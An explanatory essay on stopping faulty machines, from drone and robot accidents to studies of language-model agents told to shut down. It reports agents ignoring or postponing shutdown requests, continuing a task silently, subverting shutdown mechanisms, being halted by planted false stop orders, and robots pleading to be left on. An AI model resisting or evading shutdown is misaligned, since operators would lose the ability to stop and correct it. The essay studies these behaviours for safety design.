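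Faults that depend on timing are hard to find in tests. Suppose a command can disrupt a robot's return after a lost link only if the command arrives within a particular tenth of a second, and an operator sends one every ten seconds. About one lost link in a hundred would then trigger the fault, and testers would need 69 lost links for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Fire Scout's operators regained control by switching to a second ground control station, and that the aircraft flew again on 10 October after operating restrictions and a software update. The aircraft still accepted orders once the operators could reach it. The Register reports that operators never regained control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a manned fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

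A machine can also have a wrong model of the world and lose its link to its operators at the same time. On 21 June 2017, a Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance jet, broke up in the air near Lone Pine, California. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* traces the accident to one of the aircraft's navigators, which supply its navigation data. The aircraft kept its throttle fully open although its nose was unusually low, according to *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018). It then lost contact with both ground stations. They received one more packet of data, which showed the aircraft diving and gaining speed, before the link failed again.

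The head of the investigation also named the disabling of other navigators as a factor. This left less data for checking the false readings. The dive itself may have helped break the link, since an aircraft's antennas can lose their connection when it tips over. If so, the same fault caused the emergency and prevented the operators from responding to it.

### An order nobody meant to give

Another Global Hawk, a $45 million aircraft, crashed and was destroyed on 29 March 1999 because it obeyed a stop command. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that the aircraft was operating normally when a test range that had no part in the flight sent it the commands to arm and destroy itself. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it then shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral.

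The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff were testing the termination command for another flight. The two bases were in separate training areas, and FlightGlobal reports that the rules required ranges to coordinate radio frequencies only with others in the same area. The journalist Guy Norris wrote that the source was more than 250 km away, and the manufacturer's programme manager told him that the aircraft had been high enough to pick up the signal.

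Height matters because it extends the line of sight. Over smooth ground, an aircraft at height h can receive a direct signal from a transmitter up to a distance

d = √(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. At 100 m, that distance is about 36 km, so coordination within one range might well be enough. At 12 km it is about 390 km, which takes in every transmitter for several ranges around.

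In this case the aircraft had assessed its own condition correctly, and the termination order was wrong. An aircraft that checked such orders against its own condition might have survived, but the same check would let a faulty aircraft keep flying. Authentication avoids that trade-off because the receiver only has to verify who sent the order. NASA slides list the accident among the reasons for a new termination system. One older type of system used three radio tones in a simple sequence, and even the more secure older type had no encryption.

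### Drone boats and a humanoid on the floor

Public evidence on two US Navy accidents in 2025 comes from news reports based on unnamed sources. In the first, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the unmanned boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical help. AI Incident Database (2026) dates the accident to 23 June and includes reports of an unintended command and of a communication breakdown between the unmanned boat's own systems and external autonomy software.

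If those reports are right, the boat received or interpreted a command it should never have had. What it registered about its own state is unknown. David Jeans of Reuters attributes this accident and a second one to software failures and human error. Disconnecting the engine with a switch before the tow would have made any stray command harmless.

The second accident happened in July, off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another ran into its side and over its deck, according to Reuters. In the video described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025), the moving boat seems to continue on its course after the collision. The reports don't establish whether anyone ordered the moving boat to stop or whether its sensors had detected the stalled one. Stopping a single machine doesn't make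 it safe if others are still moving around it, so a supervisor of several boats probably needs one command that stops them all.

Less is known about a humanoid robot that malfunctioned at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Its remote connection reportedly failed, and it fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV (2026) reports that engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to have trouble switching it off. Adnkronos also describes a robot on the floor whose legs kept moving after its remote control stopped working. Neither report gives a cause. If the accounts are accurate, losing the link didn't cut power to the motors. A button on the robot's body would have been hard to press while its limbs were flailing.

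| Case | What the machine's software registered | Order | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi, 2023 | A side collision, after which it should pull over | None in time | Notice and decide |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | A lost link, correctly | Preset return | Carry out |
| Global Hawk, 2017 | False navigation data | None reported | Receive, once the link failed |
| Global Hawk, 1999 | Normal operation, correctly | Termination, sent during another test | Send: the order reached the wrong aircraft |
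| Towed boat, 2025 | Unknown | Reportedly an unintended command | Send or interpret |
| Beijing humanoid, 2026 | Unknown | Attempts to switch it off | Receive, reportedly |

None of these machines is known to have received a valid stop order, evaluated it and rejected it. But most of them had no step in which they could reject an order, so this offers little reassurance about machines that do.

### Stop requests in the middle of a task

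A language-model agent does have an acceptance step, because a stop request reaches it as text that it must interpret along with the rest of its input. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this step with recordings of agents at work. They cut each recording partway through, added a shutdown request and gave the result to a model, which had to respond as if it had been doing the work itself.

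The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the trusted operator had sent it. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

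The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model in any setting, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Qwen, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 together accounted for more than 90% of the non-compliance. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting.

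Models did not always comply with a stop request, even after its sender was confirmed. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses (roughly 180 of 21,000 trials) came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one such case, Kimi postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. Another time, it treated a request to stop for lack of budget as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

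Some of this was probably confusion. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and described no unfinished work but chose the option to postpone. A supervisor would have to treat that as a failure, though it is closer to selecting the wrong option by mistake than to refusing.

Silent continuation is harder to notice than an open refusal. On the two benchmarks, fewer than a third of the non-compliant responses contained a refusal or postponement, and most of the others just issued the next command for the task. The models' explanations are also uncertain evidence, because a separate program sorted them into categories and more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

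The effect of the request's timing was inconsistent. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the recordings to 1.2% for those near the end, partly because more responses claimed that the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it described fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

These rates may underestimate those in real work if models behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, the average estimate was 43% before the shutdown exchange and 79% with it included. The exchange therefore made the transcripts look more like tests. However, the same judges gave transcripts from real use an average of 81%, so their estimates tended to be high even when there was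 no test.

The trials also blocked any task commands, and an answer of "stop" didn't prove that a running process would have ended. They tested the model's choice, which is only one step in stopping a machine.

### Genuine orders and false ones

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests on the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature check. During Terminal-Bench tasks, they also planted a false stop order in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response was to continue the task. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

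| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a false order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

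Without the signature check, non-compliance rose for every model on at least one of the two benchmarks. DeepSeek's non-compliance fell slightly on Terminal-Bench, but the change is within the margin of error. The rise can't be attributed entirely to the missing check, because these runs also lacked the instructions that named a trusted operator and the reminder attached to each request. Continuing after a stop request also isn't clearly wrong when an agent can't tell an operator from an attacker.

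The models that most readily obeyed genuine stop orders also tended to be the easiest to halt with false ones planted as a test. Gemini stopped for 96% of genuine orders and 81% of false ones. Qwen ignored every false order, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek came closest to getting both right, stopping for 93% of genuine orders and 16% of false ones.

The comparison is rough because every false order used the same wording, a halt demanded by a human overseer, which the models rarely disobeyed when the order was genuine. Other wordings might have stopped fewer models. None of the runs with false orders included a signature check, so the results also don't show how many false orders a check would have exposed.

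### An unfinished task or a wish to stay on?

In *ShutdownMod*, an agent can decline to stop, but it can't interfere with the means of stopping it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tested agents that can interfere. In its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol. After a person pressed the stop button, the model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

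The larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Their behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general instructions, than in the user's message.

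In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined an earlier version of this experiment and reached a less alarming explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that request anyway and lose the chance to submit. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted any other next step as non-compliance, including harmless ones such as submitting the answers early.

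| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 trials. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions took priority. If Gemini had strongly valued its own survival, the threat to wipe it should have made some difference, unless it had recognised the threat as fictional. Its written reasoning often described the situation as a possible puzzle or trick.

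With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 0.6% for the models with 500 trials. The Google DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. In its version of the experiment, Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than the team's own.

The two groups' results are therefore fairly compatible, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them. In the online discussion of the post, one reader objected that a model is already reasoning in the way people worry about if it works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is no evidence of a general drive to stay on. The reply seems right about motive, and it fits Thorstad's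 doubts about the case for expecting self-preservation.

The machine's motive matters less to someone trying to stop it. An instruction written before the task began raised one model's compliance from 84% to 100%, while other models ignored an explicit instruction in most trials. Clear priorities are easy to write and worth including, but an operator can't assume they will work for an untested model or situation.

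### Faults the agent can't detect

In all these experiments, the stop order competed with a task. The agents had no malfunction that they couldn't detect, such as a broken sensor or corrupted record, and nothing in the set-up made them wrongly confident that they were working properly.

The existing compliance rates may still apply when a hidden fault doesn't change the text the model receives. For example, if a tool deletes a file but returns the message for a successful save, the model receives the same text as if the tool had worked. Its response to a plain stop request can't depend on the fault, so its compliance rate should be about the same as in the same kind of work without a fault.

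That reasoning fails if the fault is in the model or in the software that passes orders to it. For example, retraining might damage a model's ability to recognise a stop request. The reasoning also fails if the operator explains the order. None of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* described the agent as malfunctioning. They referred to reasons such as a cancelled task or a budget shortage, which nothing in the agent's record contradicted.

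An operator stopping the inspection robot would probably tell it that it was in the packing area, while the robot's own record showed it in a permitted aisle. A language-model agent in that position might stop because of the contradiction, or it might conclude that the order was false. The second response seems quite possible, since suspicion of the request was the most common reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, at 39%.

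Researchers could test this with their existing method by altering the tool results in a recording so that failing work appears successful, then sending some agents a plain stop order and others a signed order that names the fault. If naming the fault doubled non-compliance from 1.4% to 2.8%, about 1,600 independent trials in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials based on the same recording aren't fully independent, so a real study would need more, but probably far fewer than 63,000.

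## How reliable is the person who gives the command, and should a machine ever refuse?

An operator can fail to stop a faulty robot or needlessly stop a healthy one. In the earlier example, the operator ordered a stop in 80% of faulty missions and 2% of healthy ones. Over 10,000 missions, 200 of them faulty, that operator would stop 160 faulty robots and miss the other 40. The operator would also stop 196 healthy robots, so about 55% of the stop orders would be needless. Even a fairly good operator gets this result because faults are rare.

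An operator who stops robots more readily misses fewer faults but makes more needless stops. Suppose a cautious operator stops 95% of faulty robots and 10% of healthy ones, leaving 10 missed faults and 980 needless stops. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, caution increases the total harm to 1,080 units, compared with 596 for a less cautious operator. If it does 100 times as much, caution reduces the harm to 1,980 units, compared with 4,196. Telling operators to be more careful therefore only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, operators need a better view of the robots, more attention or fewer robots to watch.

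### What makes operators miss faults

People miss more when they have been watching for a long time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Supervising reliable robots is a similar job, and making the robots more reliable makes it duller and gives the supervisor less practice at recognising a fault.

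Trust can also stop people from acting on what they have seen. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a room, and half of them saw it guide badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes one such failure, in which the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice. Artificial smoke then set off an alarm, and all 26 volunteers followed the robot when it pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

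Only 13 of these people had seen the robot fail, so the true share who would follow such a robot could be as low as about 79%, at 95% confidence. People may also have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that the volunteers may have known they were safe, been polite, or thought following the robot was part of the experiment.

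Other experiments gave different results, so people evidently don't follow robots in every situation. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes later simulated evacuations in which most people followed a crowd instead of the robot. Following a robot's directions in smoke also differs from supervising a machine from a console.

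One detail probably does carry over to the inspection robot. Volunteers questioned the robot in the emergency only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The inspection robot's error isn't obvious to a supervisor whose screen shows it in the permitted aisle. Repeated errors don't reliably make people wary either. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults' trust in a robot that bathed them fell when it began making errors, then recovered while the errors continued. Their trust in a feeding robot stayed lower.

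People with only a partial view make errors even when they are alert and suspicious. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and complained that they lacked the information to control the trucks properly, including a 360-degree view.

An operator who takes over a machine can also make mistakes in handling it. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a safety driver had to intervene significantly more often during a remote driver's first 200 km. Common reasons were braking late for a stop sign and braking too hard when something unexpected happened. An operator who takes over only in emergencies could need years to reach 200 km.

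### One supervisor and twenty robots

Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 robots and, on average, each needs three minutes of help after every two hours of work. Together they need about an hour of help every two hours, so the supervisor is busy about half the time. If the calls come at random, 46% of them will arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot. The share is slightly below half because a robot that is already waiting can't call again.

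The table assumes that some calls take much longer than three minutes and others much less, as is usual in models of telephone queues.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Calls that must wait | Average wait for those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 22% | 3.7 minutes |
| 20 | 48% | 46% | 5.1 minutes |
| 30 | 70% | 68% | 8.0 minutes |

If two supervisors share the calls from 40 robots, only 30% of calls have to wait, because both supervisors are rarely busy at the same time.

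These figures cover only robots that ask for help. A robot that wrongly judges itself healthy never asks, so the supervisor has to notice the fault between calls from other robots. A supervisor who would catch 80% of faults when free, and none while helping another robot, would catch about 42% overall. Even that figure assumes that a free supervisor can watch 20 robots as closely as one.

Colley and colleagues had 23 participants guide simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. They could handle several cars, but their performance got worse, and pilot tests had shown that four at once was very demanding. In the 20-robot example, four or more robots would need help at once about 4% of the time. The simulation had no radio delay, so real operators may well do worse.

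Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a much higher ratio of cars to agents. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If each car needed as much help as the robots in the example, every agent would have about 64 minutes of work an hour. Waymo's cars must therefore need much less help, though some will also be parked.

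Outsiders can't easily work out the real waiting times. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene and how long the connection takes. Its report describes safety practices that vary from company to company and a lack of transparency.

### People who hesitate to press the button

An operator who has noticed a fault may still hesitate to stop the machine, especially if it seems alive. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

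In a study by Horstmann and colleagues, a robot begged 43 people to leave it on and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent. People who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Surprisingly, those who heard the objection took longer when the robot had behaved like a machine beforehand (14.4 seconds) than when it had chatted about itself (6.2 seconds). The researchers suggest that a sudden emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

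A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 8 m during an extra 5.3 seconds of hesitation. But these people had no reason to hurry, and some left the robot on simply because the choice was theirs.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed that choice. They told 106 people in advance to switch off a Nao robot at the end of a task. The robot then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five people (33%) did not switch it off, including any who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The study had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show how much of this the plea caused. The figure is close to the 30% in the earlier experiment, even though these people had a clear instruction. Neither study tested whether an operator would hesitate as often over a robot that was about to hurt someone.

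People in the earlier experiment also had trouble with Nao's button, which produces a status report when pressed once and switches the robot off only when held down. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed the experimenter's help, although all of them had heard the instructions shortly before. An emergency stop that takes a single press avoids this problem.

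Even an industrial robot arm can seem to die when someone switches it off. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students switched off an arm that had appeared to follow their work with interest. When all its motors cut out at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". When the arm folded itself up slowly first, only three of 20 described it negatively. Folding takes time and working motors, so it suits the end of a shift better than an emergency. It might also help to warn people who have only seen gentle shutdowns that an emergency stop looks worse.

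### When stopping does harm

Obeying a stop order can sometimes cause harm. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, a robot that halts while lifting a patient may leave the patient suspended, and a legged robot that stops may fall on someone. These cases are the main argument for letting a machine refuse.

Waymo's driverless taxis can already reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This protects the car from bad advice by someone with a poor view, but a car with a wrong model of its surroundings could also reject good advice.

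The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave their robots a checklist for deciding whether to carry out an order. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, which they wrote in 2017, lists five questions:

- Does the robot know how to do it?
- Is it physically able to do it?
- Is it able to do it right now?
- Does its role, or its relationship to the speaker, oblige it to do it?
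- Would doing it break an ethical or other norm, for instance by causing needless damage?

In one test, a person ordered a small humanoid robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot replied that there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked off the edge and the person caught it. The robot could not check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into badly damaging itself.

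Their other examples include a kitchen robot that hears "pour the oil" while it is still beside a hot stove, and a car whose passenger demands more speed on ice. Refusing is safer in both cases because the robot then does less, whereas a robot that refuses a stop command carries on with what it was doing. The checklist is therefore better suited to recalls, such as an order to reverse towards base when someone is standing behind the robot.

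A position error can also make the answers wrong. The inspection robot knows how to stop and is physically able to, but its location determines whether it can stop safely "right now" and whether stopping would do damage. If it mistakenly places itself in a fire doorway, it will answer both questions wrongly. Whether it is obliged to stop depends less on its surroundings, but it must still recognise who sent the order.

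### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game showed that an erring human weakens a robot's reason to wait for permission. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives many orders and uses them to learn what a person wants. They measure the advantage of letting it decide for itself as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

where R is the value of an action to the person. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a correct model never has a negative advantage. It has a positive one unless it always ends up obeying, which is best only if the person never makes mistakes.

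For example, a delivery robot might learn from many orders that its owner cares most about undamaged goods. When the owner carelessly orders it to carry a box of glasses over cobbles, the robot takes the smooth road instead, and the glasses arrive unbroken.

But suppose the owner chose the cobbles because the smooth road passes a hospital and the robot is noisy. If the robot's model doesn't include noise, the order looks like a mistake, and so will every later order given for the same reason. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, sometimes so much that they did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better than the one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, and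 letting robots decide more for themselves only in the long term.

Their model concerns what a person wants, not faults in the robot, but it implies a problem for stop orders. The robot won't obey even its first order if the ordered action isn't the best choice under any preference its model allows the person to have. The inspection robot's software may be unable to represent an error in its position estimate. It would then find no reason to stop in an empty permitted aisle, so it would treat the order as a mistake. Adding the possibility of a fault to the model would help, unless the robot then rated that possibility as negligible.

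### Who would do the refusing?

In the example with 10,000 missions, the operator sends 356 stop orders, 160 to faulty robots and 196 to healthy ones. If an immediate stop would be dangerous in 2% of cases and healthy robots always recognise this, they would correctly refuse about four of their 196 orders. If faulty robots wrongly detect such a danger 10% of the time, they would wrongly refuse about 16 of their 160.

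Most refusals would therefore come from the robots that most needed stopping. These robots could also be very confident, because the error that made them dangerous would also give them their reason for refusing. An operator couldn't use a robot's confidence to tell whether its refusal was justified.

The conclusion can reverse when a dangerous stop does much more harm than a wrongly refused one. For example, if a wrongly refused stop does 10 units of harm and a dangerous stop does 100, the 16 wrong refusals cause 160 units of harm and the four correct ones prevent 400. Such a difference is plausible for cars and railway crossings, but not for a robot that inspects gauges. Outright refusal is still crude, because stopping a few seconds later or in another way would usually prevent the same harm.

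### Four rules compared

Under an **always obey** rule, the machine stops at once, wherever it is. A faulty machine only has to recognise the order, and it doesn't need to do even that if the order cuts its power. But it may stop in a bad place and need someone to move it. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, though they have done so only in training. At that speed, a car would take about 22 seconds to travel the 20 m needed to clear a crossing.

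A machine that **obeys and objects** stops first and only then reports why stopping may be a mistake. In another experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower it had built, and 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Everyone whose robot did not protest had it knock the tower down.

A faulty machine that objects after it has stopped can't prevent the stop, but it may still persuade the operator to restart it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself. The machine should therefore send evidence the operator can check, such as a live camera picture, without pleading to be restarted.

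The machine may delay obeying a stop command for a few seconds, after which a separate timer stops it. The timer has to work even if the machine's judgement fails. Designers should assume that a faulty machine will use the whole delay every time. For the inspection robot, two seconds at 1.5 m/s adds 3 m to the stopping distance. A car crossing a railway at 5 m/s needs four seconds to cover 20 m, but a faulty car at 30 miles an hour would travel 54 m in that time, so the limit should apply to distance as well as time.

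**The machine may choose how to stop, but never whether to stop.** A robot lifting a patient might hold still or lower them onto the bed, and a car might brake in its lane or pull over. This rule requires the most of a faulty machine, which must recognise the order, choose a suitable way to stop and carry it out. The Cruise taxi's software made a harmful choice of this kind when it pulled over after the collision, although it had not received a stop order.

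| Rule | What a faulty machine must still do | What a wrong model of the world can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Recognise the order, or nothing if the order cuts the power | Nothing new |
| Obey and object | The same, for the stop itself | A false objection that persuades the operator |
| Delay within a fixed limit | Nothing, if the timer and its power cut are separate | A needless delay, up to the limit |
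| Choose how to stop | Recognise the order, choose a way to stop and carry it out | A harmful way of stopping |

Always obeying seems best for the inspection robot, because a needless stop usually wastes only a few minutes. The robot can report its objection afterwards. Letting the machine choose how to stop is easier to justify for a car or a patient-lifting robot, provided it chooses from a short list and within a time limit that a separate device enforces. When the time runs out, that device can apply the car's brakes or lock the lifting robot's joints.

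A drone carrying a passenger is a harder case, because cutting its motors when the limit expires could kill them. Unless it has a parachute that works without the autopilot, it must rely on its own software to land, even when the operator wants it down because that software seems to be failing.
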